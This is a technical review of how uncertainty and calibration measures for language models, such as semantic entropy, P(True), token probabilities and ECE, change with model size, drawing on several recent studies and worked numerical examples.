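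Architecture can also vary within a family. Qwen3 30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3B parameters per token, while Qwen3 32B uses all of its parameters. The 30B model had the higher AUROC on all three signals, for example 0.733 against 0.688 on token probabilities. But the 32B model was better when the researchers measured agreement between repeated answers, at 0.817 against 0.789. Tao and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models may give better estimates, but say there are too few comparable pairs to be sure.

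DeepSeek's 671B models, the largest in the study, add little on this point because they returned no valid token probabilities. Above 405B, the study has results only for stated confidence and hedging.

### Does a larger sibling always do better?

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared small and large models on 1,810 medical exam questions from 11 specialties. The ten open models wrote out an answer and marked one of four options. To measure semantic entropy, the researchers drew ten answers per question, shuffled the options each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen. The results below come from a run at a sampling temperature of 1 (higher temperatures produce more varied answers).

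| Smaller and larger model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 58.3% and 78.4% | 0.806 and 0.873 | 0.048 and 0.040 |
| Two biomedical Llama 3 models, 8B and 70B | 66.6% and 69.9% | 0.781 and 0.856 | 0.030 and 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 47.4% and 60.2% | 0.665 and 0.708 | 0.078 and 0.040 |

AUROC improved with size in all three pairs. Calibration improved in two but got much worse in the biomedical pair. But only the Llama 3.1 pair is a fair test of size, because different developers made the two biomedical models, and Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model while Mistral 7B is not.

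Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, doesn't fit the trend. It answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.868, well above Llama 3.1 8B and about level with the 70B model. In the main runs, at a temperature of 0.6, it had the highest AUROC of any model, significantly ahead of a 32B reasoning model. Its calibration was among the worst. A weak model can have a high AUROC if its wrong answers vary from sample to sample, because this makes them easy to tell from its right ones.

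On these questions, AUROC fell from 3B to 8B and rose from 8B to 70B, so a researcher who compared only two sizes could have found either trend.

### How much size matters beside the choice of method

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models that answer questions about images. They compared three sizes from each of four model series, InternVL 2, InternVL 3.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. The sizes were 2B, 7B or 8B, and a larger one between 26B and 72B.

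AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods when averaged over the twelve models, but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models when averaged over methods. The researchers conclude that how well uncertainty ranks the answers depends mainly on the method, and that model family, generation and size have a limited effect.

That comparison somewhat understates the role of the model. The average for each model includes only three methods, the best of each kind, so weak methods could not widen the range. Averaging also hides the fact that the three methods respond differently to size:

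| Method | 2B | 7B to 8B | 26B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses how similar the sampled answers are instead of sorting them into groups. The last method uses the most uncertain token in an extra answer generated at a temperature of 1. Neither method improved much with model size. P(True) improved by about 0.09 on average and did not decline at any step in any series.

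Size made much more difference to how many questions a model could answer within a set error limit. Seifi and colleagues measured the largest share of questions a model could answer with an error rate of at most 20% if it declined those it was least certain about. This share ranged from 20% to 61% across models, a wider range than across methods. In Qwen2-VL, it rose from 44% at 7B to 58% at 72B.

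Accuracy explains much of that gain. With accuracy a and a permitted error rate r, even a model that ranks all its correct answers above its wrong ones can answer at most a / (1 − r) of the questions. If r is 20%, a model with 48% accuracy can answer at most 60% of the questions, and one with 61.2% accuracy can answer up to 76.5%. A larger model can therefore be more useful without being better at recognizing its errors.

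### When the wording changes

A confidence score should stay the same if someone rephrases the instruction and the answer does not change. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether it does, and whether larger models do better. They applied ten methods to 11 models, with known sizes from 7B to 123B, on four sets of factual questions. They measured three properties:

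- Robustness: confidence stays the same when the instruction is worded differently but the answer has the same meaning.
- Stability: different phrasings of the same answer receive the same confidence.
- Sensitivity: answers with different meanings receive different confidence.

AUROC and ECE can miss the last of these. The researchers simulated a signal that reflected each question's difficulty but did not depend on the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, but a sensitivity of zero, so it could not help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

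The real methods were mostly robust and stable but had low sensitivity. All three properties improved slightly but inconsistently with size. For verbalized confidence, larger models were generally more robust and stable, but sensitivity rose only in some families. The other kinds of method showed even less of a pattern. The researchers rescaled the scores within each family, method and dataset before plotting them against size, so the trend lines show the direction of change but not how much a given method gains in its original units.

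They also found that AUROC and ECE improved less with model size than earlier studies had reported. They attribute this to earlier work often looking only at particular signals, such as token probabilities or verbalized confidence. A trend found for one signal may not apply to the others.

### Larger models with larger answer sets

An earlier paper, *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), measured uncertainty by the size of the answer sets that conformal prediction returns. On two of the five tasks, Qwen-72B was more accurate than Qwen-14B but had larger answer sets, meaning it was more uncertain by this measure.

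This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies only to coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer. The size of the sets depends on how the model spreads its probabilities.

A more accurate model can have larger prediction sets. Suppose a small model gets 75% of four-option questions right, and gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 whenever it is wrong. A larger model gets 85% right, but gives the correct option only 0.05 when it is wrong. To reach 90% coverage, both models' sets must include the correct option on some questions that the model gets wrong. The small model's sets must therefore contain every option with a probability of at least 0.30, which is at most three options. The larger model's sets must contain every option with a probability of at least 0.05, which may be all four. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, but it gives the correct option a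 lower probability when it does, which lowers the threshold for all its sets and can make them larger.

The guarantee can also fail in practice. Testoni and Calixto built answer sets for three 70B models with a coverage target of 90%, using separate exam questions to set the cutoff. DeepSeek-R1-70B covered 93.8% and a biomedical model 90.1%, but Llama 3.1 70B covered only 85.5%. With 870 test questions, its 4.5-point shortfall is more than three times the expected sampling error. The cutoff questions were probably not quite exchangeable with the test questions. Llama 3.1 70B also had the smallest sets, averaging 1.08 options, so it would have seemed the most certain of the three models judging by set size alone.

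### Is the best method at 8B still the best at 70B?

To answer this question, a study has to run several methods on a small and a large model from the same series. Tao and colleagues tested repeated sampling only in an appendix, on Qwen3 models up to 32B. They drew ten more answers and used the share that agreed with the original answer as its confidence. The table includes that test and the other comparisons where these studies report figures by model size. VL-Uncertainty, in the last row, is a sampling method that blurs the image and rephrases the question before each new answer.

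| Study | Models | Score | Best at 7B to 8B | Best at the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, no sampling | AUROC | Hedging, 0.755 | Hedging, 0.729 |
| Tao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, no sampling | ECE | Hedging, 0.334 | Token probabilities, 0.153 |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and 32B | AUROC | Sample agreement, 0.734 (hedging 0.732) | Sample agreement, 0.817 (hedging 0.705) |
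| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and 32B | ECE | Sample agreement, 0.226 | Sample agreement, 0.082 |
| Seifi and colleagues | Four series, 7B to 8B and 26B to 72B | AUROC, all answers | Kernel language entropy, 0.75 | P(True), 0.75 (kernel language entropy 0.74) |
| Seifi and colleagues | Four series, 7B to 8B and 26B to 72B | AUROC, long answers | VL-Uncertainty, 0.75 | P(True), 0.76 |

The best method changed in three of the six comparisons. In Llama 3.1, the ECE ranking of the three signals reversed, and hedging went from the best calibrated at 8B to the worst at 405B. Estimated as before by adding ECE to accuracy, average confidence rose from about 0.78 to 0.91 for hedging words, but only from 0.82 to 0.88 for token probabilities. However, the ECEs of the three signals were within about 0.03 of each other at both sizes, so a user would have lost little by keeping the method that was best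 at 8B.

In Qwen3, sample agreement ranked first and hedging second at both 8B and 32B, but the gap was much larger at 32B. At 8B, their AUROCs were practically the same, and a researcher could reasonably have recommended hedging because it needs only one answer. At 32B, sample agreement was ahead by 0.112. Tao and colleagues call its AUROC advantage marginal, which is true at 8B but not at 32B.

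Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy was the strongest method overall in models from 3B to 70B, but they give exact figures by method for only two large reasoning models. In DeepSeek-R1-70B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.837, against 0.661 for average token probability. In s1.1, a 32B model, the figures were 0.861 and 0.735. Together with the Qwen3 result, this suggests that we can fairly safely extrapolate sampling's lead over token probabilities from 8B to 70B. The same is not true of its lead over P(True), at least for questions about images, where that lead shrank as model size increased and then disappeared.

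None of these studies ranks all four kinds of signal above 123B. The 405B ranking comes from one model on one exam and covers only signals that need a single answer. Hedging was also the best of the three on average across all 80 models, but another benchmark, SALT, ranks the methods differently.

### Where the task matters more than size

Several of these rankings change more with the type of question or answer than with the model. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues found that P(True) had a higher AUROC than the probability of the whole answer (0.73 against 0.68). On PopQA, which asks about famous and obscure people and things, the probability of the whole answer had the higher AUROC (0.84 against 0.80). Both results are averages over the same models, so model size cannot explain the change.

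Scores also depend on the subject of the questions. Across their 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that the AUROC of hedging was on average more than 10% higher in maths, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. Testoni and Calixto measured a semantic-entropy AUROC for GPT-4.1 of 0.71 in clinical laboratory science and 0.95 in clinical psychology. The second figure is very uncertain because the model got only about six of the 106 psychology questions wrong.

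Seifi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they changed only the length of the answer. They gave their twelve models the same 218 questions from MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images, asking once for only the final answer and once for a detailed one.

| Method | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.74 | 0.57 |
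| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Token entropy outperformed P(True) by 0.11 on short answers but did worse by 0.16 on long ones. The gap between the two methods therefore changed by 0.27 with answer length, but by less than 0.1 between the 2B models and the 26B to 72B models, averaged over all the benchmarks. A ranking measured on one-word answers from an 8B model may therefore not hold even for long answers from the same model.

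## Do a model's own probabilities become better calibrated as it grows?

In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, the ECE of token probabilities generally fell as models grew. We can learn little from this about the probabilities themselves, because the score for a whole response is not the probability of any event, and nothing in a model's training pushes that score towards the share of correct answers. Pretraining does give a reason to expect calibration in the probability that a model assigns to a single token.

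### Why next-token training should calibrate

In pretraining, the log loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain token follows a context with true probability p, and the model assigns it probability q. The expected loss and its derivative are:

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

dL/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

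The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, but 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. (These figures use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat.)

Calibration requires much less than finding the true probability for every context, which no real model does. Suppose that the tokens to which a model assigns 0.7 come next only 60% of the time. Lowering 0.7 to 0.6 in all those cases would cut the loss by 0.023 nats per case, without the model learning anything new about the text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls such corrections "easy wins" and argues that pretraining should make them. This argument does not involve parameter count, so it predicts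 calibration in small models as well as large ones and gives no particular reason for calibration to improve with size.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated 45 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families. This reduced log loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%, so the token probabilities were already close to calibrated on average.

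However, an average over all tokens can hide miscalibration on a few of them. If a model's log loss is 2 nats per token, 0.34% of that is 0.0068 nats. If the model gave one token in a hundred a probability of 0.7 where 0.6 was right, correcting this would lower the average loss by only 0.0002 nats per token. A model could therefore pass this test and still be clearly overconfident on the few tokens that carry facts.

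Larger models have lower log loss, but not necessarily because they are better calibrated. Suppose a word comes next nine times in ten in one kind of context and one time in ten in another, and both kinds are equally common. A small model that cannot tell them apart gives the word a probability of 0.5 every time. A larger model that can tell them apart gives it 0.9 in the first kind and 0.1 in the second. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the small model's loss is 0.693 nats and the larger model's is 0.325.

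In the extreme case Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is fully calibrated but almost useless. They split log loss into an irreducible part, due to the unpredictability of text, and a reducible part. For a calibrated model, the reducible part is exactly the information in the context that the model does not use. The predictable fall in loss with size can therefore come entirely from better discrimination between contexts.

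### From tokens to answers

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated confidence in answers, because a model can word the same answer in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", as Nakkiran and colleagues point out. Suppose it gives these wordings probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 goes to answers that name other cities. Each number may be a good forecast of how a text would continue, but the model's confidence that the capital is Paris is the sum of the three Paris probabilities, 0.80. A score computed from the first wording alone would greatly understate that confidence.

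A model can also be calibrated over all text but miscalibrated on particular kinds of question. For example, it could be overconfident about law and underconfident about trivia, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

### Multiple-choice questions in models up to 52B

One way to avoid the problem of phrasing is to make the answer a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using base models of 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters. They listed the options with letters and compared the letters' probabilities. They would not have expected calibration without visible options, because a model can split its probability between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

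On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, ECE fell as the models grew. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration also improved with size on true/false questions. When models judged their own free-form answers with P(True), most measures of performance also improved with size. These judgements were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them.

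This is a cleaner test of size than most later work because one developer trained all four models, each on 850 billion tokens. However, the larger models had far less text relative to their size, with about 16 tokens per parameter at 52B and about 1,060 at 800M.

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was better with lettered options than in BIG Bench's default format, and better with five examples in the prompt than with none. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. Across tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

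### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured what they call semantic calibration for free-text answers. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.70. The model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

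Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.70 on many questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its log loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of its favoured answer. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The harder question is whether a model can learn the adjustment. It writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on a phrasing. It can do that only if its internal state at that point already contains how likely it is to end up with each answer. The account therefore gives two conditions for calibration over meanings:

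- The model is a base model, or has at least had all its training with log loss.
- The question alone is enough for the model to predict how its own answers will be distributed over meanings. It does not have to know which answer is right.

The questions must also resemble the training text. TruthfulQA may not meet this requirement because it collects common misconceptions, so the researchers would not be surprised by poor calibration on it. The second condition usually fails for hard maths problems with a written chain of thought, because the final answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet produced.

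Only the equivalence between calibration and loss has a full proof. Experiments and proofs of weaker statements support the claims that pretraining removes all easily learned errors and that predicting its own answers makes the correction easy for a model.

To test the second condition, the researchers used Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models answered in a word or number, in a full sentence, or with a chain of thought. For each of the 15 combinations of size and answer style, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter's prediction was close to the real distribution. Both the prediction and the calibration were poor when models used a chain of thought, and when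 the 0.5B model answered in sentences. So size may matter at the bottom of the range, where a model is apparently too weak to anticipate its own answer.

In their main experiment, the researchers ran over 650 evaluations of models from 0.5B to 72B on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Without chain of thought, nearly all base models were well calibrated, including models of 1B or less. Developers often keep their training details private, so the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in these base models. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence, but this miscalibration is an effect of post-training rather than size.

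### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different probabilities. On lettered questions, a model has to match each option to its label and put the right probability on the label. A small model might have a sensible distribution over free-text answers but be poor at converting it into probabilities for (A), (B) and (C). If so, calibration on multiple-choice questions would improve with size because larger models handle the format better. The sensitivity to format that Kadavath and colleagues found supports this explanation.

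It also fits the theory that pretraining removes errors that are easy to learn and common enough to affect the loss. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options are probably a small part of the training text, so a small model could still make errors on them that a large one corrects. This is a conjecture, because neither group measured both kinds of calibration on the same series of models.

Semantic calibration might also show no trend simply because the error is already small at 1B, which would leave a larger model little to improve.

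Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier work found that calibration improved with model size on multiple-choice questions, but they did not find this for semantic calibration. Both studies found no link between accuracy and calibration error, one across tasks and the other across base models.

This is some evidence that if an 8B base model is well calibrated over the meanings of its short answers, a 70B base model probably is too on similar questions. On multiple-choice questions, the 8B model's expected calibration error is more likely to overstate the 70B model's. Neither inference covers discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, because a small model can be calibrated by having low confidence in most of its answers.

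### Entropy in long texts

Short answers give errors little time to build up. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, examined texts of up to 1,024 tokens. They compared two averages for each model: the entropy of the text it generates, which measures how uncertain it is as it writes, and its log loss on text written by people. The entropy calibration error, EntCE, is the gap between them:

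EntCE = |entropy of generated text − log loss on human text|

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if a model's token probabilities are calibrated on human text, its average entropy on that text equals its log loss. But when a model generates text, each new token depends on the ones it has already generated, so a slightly odd word may make its later predictions much less certain. Token probabilities can therefore be almost perfectly calibrated on human text while the entropy of generated text is still too high.

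Cao and colleagues found this pattern in base models. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from token to token, but the entropy of generated text kept rising. On prose, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

They analysed a much simpler model to see why size might help so little. This model only memorizes how often each token occurred in its training data. Its output is normal until it produces a token that occurred exactly once in training, and close to random after that. The chance of producing such a token depends on how much of the text rare tokens make up. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 1, the tenth most common token is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. When α is 1.5, it is about a thirtieth as frequent, so rare tokens make up less of the text.

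In this simple model, the chance of going wrong at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. That suggests the following relation for real models:

log EntCE = (1/α − 1) log m + C

EntCE is the gap defined above, α describes how quickly token frequencies fall off, and C is a constant. To fit this to real models, the researchers used the number of parameters for m, assuming that model size and training data grow in proportion. The coefficient (1/α − 1) is the scaling exponent, and the closer it is to zero, the less a larger model narrows the gap.

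For α = 1.5, the exponent is 1/1.5 − 1, or −1/3. A model ten times as large then has 10^(−1/3), or 46%, of the original error, and cutting the error to a tenth requires a model 1,000 times as large. With an exponent of −0.10, the same cut requires a model ten billion times as large.

The researchers measured α at 0.918 for Wikipedia articles, 1.114 for stories from an online writing forum, and 1.5 for solutions to programming contests. They then measured EntCE in 19 base models with 410M to 72B parameters. The last two columns of the table apply the approximate measured exponents to a move from 8B to 70B.

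| Model families | Exponent, articles and stories | Exponent, code | Error left at 70B, articles and stories | Error left at 70B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0.0 | about −0.2 | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 | 75% | 47% |
| Predicted by the relation | 0.089 (articles), −0.10 (stories) | −0.33 | 121%, 80% | 49% |

The match is fairly good, given how simple the model behind the relation is. The positive exponent for articles should not count as a prediction that larger models get worse, because the derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, whose frequencies can add up to one only if α is above 1. It is safer to read the exponent as about zero.

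With only three datasets, two of which have similar values of α, many other explanations could account for the difference between prose and code. The relation also does not explain why the newer families improved faster with size than the older ones on the same text. Cao and colleagues suspect a change in training data, particularly a late stage of pretraining on cleaner and less varied text. They cannot check this because only the Pythia developers published their training details.

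EntCE compares two averages without checking whether answers are correct, so it cannot show whether a model's confidence in a particular claim is justified. It does raise a problem for token-based uncertainty scores on long outputs, because part of a base model's uncertainty late in a text comes from its own drift rather than the difficulty of the question. On prose, a 70B base model would have nearly as much of this drift as an 8B one. Developers and users reduce it through post-training or by excluding unlikely tokens during generation, but both methods raise the log loss.

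### A test with accuracy held equal

Larger models can look better calibrated just because they are more accurate. This happens with stated confidence, which is nearly constant across sizes according to *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). One way to remove the effect of accuracy is to compare models only on questions where they perform equally well.

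In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 14B. They used science, maths and health questions from MMLU-Pro, keeping only those on which the three models agreed. The models got 780 of these right and 656 wrong, so each had an accuracy of 54.3%. Their Brier scores, which measure the mean squared error of the probabilities (lower is better), worsened with each step up in size, by a large amount from 8B to 12B and a smaller one from 12B to 14B.

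These probabilities did not come from the models' output. They came from probes, which the researchers had trained on deliberately easy questions. All three models got more than 90% of these right. On the full set of test questions, the same kind of probe gave the opposite trend:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, probe before the answer | Brier score, probe after the answer | Brier score of a constant forecast |
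|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.552 | 0.423 | 0.232 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.453 | 0.387 | 0.249 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68.0% | 0.219 | 0.265 | 0.218 |

The last column gives the score for assigning every answer a probability equal to the model's accuracy. None of the probes beat that score. Their training data contained few wrong answers, and they were far too confident on harder questions, especially for the two weaker models. Much of the apparent benefit of size in the full set therefore comes from larger models being more accurate, which brings their accuracy closer to the probes' high confidence. The equal-accuracy test removes this effect.

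But the worsening in the equal-accuracy test could also come from how the researchers trained the probes. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, Llama got 7.1% wrong, Gemma 2.9% and Phi-4 2.1%. If their error rates on the 1,000 training questions were similar, Llama's probe learned from about 71 wrong answers and Phi-4's from only about 21. A probe trained on fewer wrong answers is likely to be more overconfident, however well calibrated the model's own probabilities are. The researchers also trained probes on versions of the models they had deliberately made less certain, and found no consistent trend with size.

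The Brier score also depends on discrimination, so a worse score at equal accuracy does not necessarily mean worse calibration. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only questions on which the three models agree probably selects extreme cases, which are either easy or too hard for all three. This selection leaves out the questions that a larger model can answer but a smaller one cannot.

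Three models are also very few. Each comes from a different developer, with its own data and post-training, and the largest has less than twice as many parameters as the smallest. Even if size had no effect, the three scores would worsen with each increase in size one time in six.

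## Do signals based on repeated sampling keep working in larger models?

Researchers can compare the meanings of whole sampled answers so that differences in phrasing don't count as uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy, a common baseline in later papers on sampling methods.

### Semantic entropy step by step

1. The researcher draws several answers to the same question from one model, changing only the random seed.
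2. The researcher groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that anyone who knows the question and one answer could infer the other. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
3. The researcher adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of a group. H is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings.

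For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". In the context of the question, the first three answers entail one another, so they form one group. If every answer counts equally, that group has a probability of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each. The entropy is then 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322, or 0.95 nats. Without the grouping, the five different strings would give 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples, and the entropy would not reflect that most of the answers agree on Canberra.

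If all five answers had said Canberra, H would be zero. It would also be zero if all five had said Sydney.

The standard version of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The discrete version only counts answers, as in the example, so it also works on closed models that return only text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the two versions performed similarly.

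The grouping step can make a correct answer look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when a television service was launched. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the grouping step put them in separate groups.

### What the founding papers reported by size

Kuhn and colleagues tested Meta's OPT base models at 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B and 30B, sampling ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose steadily with model size, and so did its lead over the other methods. At 30B, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage given to the model.

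In their CoQA results, the ten answers to a question that the 30B model got wrong had 1.77 different meanings on average. For the average to be that low, all ten answers must have had the same meaning for at least 23% of those questions. Semantic entropy gives such errors its highest possible confidence, so it can't flag them.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested chat and instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, Falcon at 7B and 40B, and Mistral 7B. Across these six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. This is direct evidence that the result holds from 7B to 70B, though for models from 2023. P(True) was weaker at every size but seemed to improve as models grew, and the researchers thought it might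 become more competitive in very capable models.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" uses semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random seed could have produced a different one. According to the paper, the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. The paper also tests a classifier trained on hidden states, which can in principle detect both kinds of error. Because semantic entropy beat the classifier, the paper infers that confabulations were a principal kind of error. Whether this is still true of a larger model depends on which errors disappear as models grow.

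### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors separately. They first took each model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed one another, and inconsistent if at least one had a different meaning.

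On TriviaQA and SciQ, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The comparison covered nine instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 at 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, and Llama 3 models at 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B.

They then tested how well existing methods detect each kind of error in four models of 7B to 14B. For each model they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one and all inconsistent in the other, and added equal numbers of correct answers. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy, computed from ten samples:

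| Model | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.825 | 0.478 | 0.912 | 0.445 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.821 | 0.363 | 0.909 | 0.449 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.876 | 0.543 | 0.907 | 0.443 |

The low values are close to inevitable because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for having none of the disagreement that semantic entropy measures. Semantic entropy therefore rates these errors as at least as certain as any correct answer, and as more certain than a correct answer whose samples differ in meaning.

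Other signals also did badly, which was less predictable. On self-consistent errors, token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.63, and P(True) had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75. Both did better on inconsistent errors in every model and on both question sets. Switching to another simple signal therefore recovers only part of the lost performance.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the problem in Qwen3 8B and a 21B mixture-of-experts model from Baidu. On questions where all samples had the same meaning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every answer had the same score. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong.

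*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a refinement of semantic entropy, the similarity-based measure that Seifi and colleagues later tested. It reports better results than semantic entropy across 60 combinations of model and dataset, with models of up to 70B. But the version of the measure that works on groups is still zero when all samples form one group, just as semantic entropy is.

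Small models can also repeat their mistakes. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) used semantic entropy to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. Gemma 3 1B answered between 35% and 60% of the questions wrong, depending on the benchmark, yet its five samples almost always agreed, so its semantic entropy was near zero on every benchmark. Samples from the even smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B often disagreed, and the method worked. The percentages are rough because each benchmark had only 20 to 50 questions, but the contrast suggests that model family matters as well as size.

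### What a larger share of repeated errors would do to AUROC

AUROC is an average over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer in each pair is either self-consistent or inconsistent. If the correct answers are the same in both cases, the overall AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

AUROC = s × AUROC(self-consistent) + (1 − s) × AUROC(inconsistent)

Here s is the share of errors that are self-consistent. The table applies this formula to Llama 3.1 8B's AUROCs on SciQ, which are 0.461 and 0.882 for semantic entropy and 0.625 and 0.763 for P(True). The error counts are invented for illustration.

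| | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | s | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 30 | 70 | 30% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Larger model | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The larger model makes half as many errors as the smaller one, and no more self-consistent errors, in which repeated samples give the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy detects self-consistent and inconsistent errors each as well as it did in the smaller model. Its overall AUROC still falls by 0.13, because the larger model no longer makes most of the errors that semantic entropy could detect.

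P(True) depends less on disagreement between samples, so its performance also drops less. With these values, it overtakes semantic entropy once self-consistent errors exceed 42% of the total. This could help explain why P(True) caught up with kernel language entropy in the larger models that Seifi and colleagues tested, although they did not count self-consistent errors.

Self-consistent errors also limit the AUROC of any method based only on disagreement. In the best case, the method ranks every inconsistent error below every correct answer, and all correct answers are as unanimous as the self-consistent errors. A pair of one correct answer and one error then scores 1 if the error is inconsistent and one half if it is self-consistent. If s is the share of errors that are self-consistent, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2, which is 0.85 when s is 30% and 0.70 when s is 60%.

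### How far to trust the count of repeated errors

Tan and colleagues counted errors in models of up to 72B but measured detection only up to 14B, so a lower AUROC at 70B is only inferred from the increase in repeated errors. This inference assumes that the two component AUROCs stay the same, but they might improve. A larger model may give its correct answers more consistently, which would make inconsistent errors easier to detect. If s rose from 30% to 40% while the component AUROCs rose from 0.46 to 0.49 and from 0.88 to 0.95, the overall AUROC would rise slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77.

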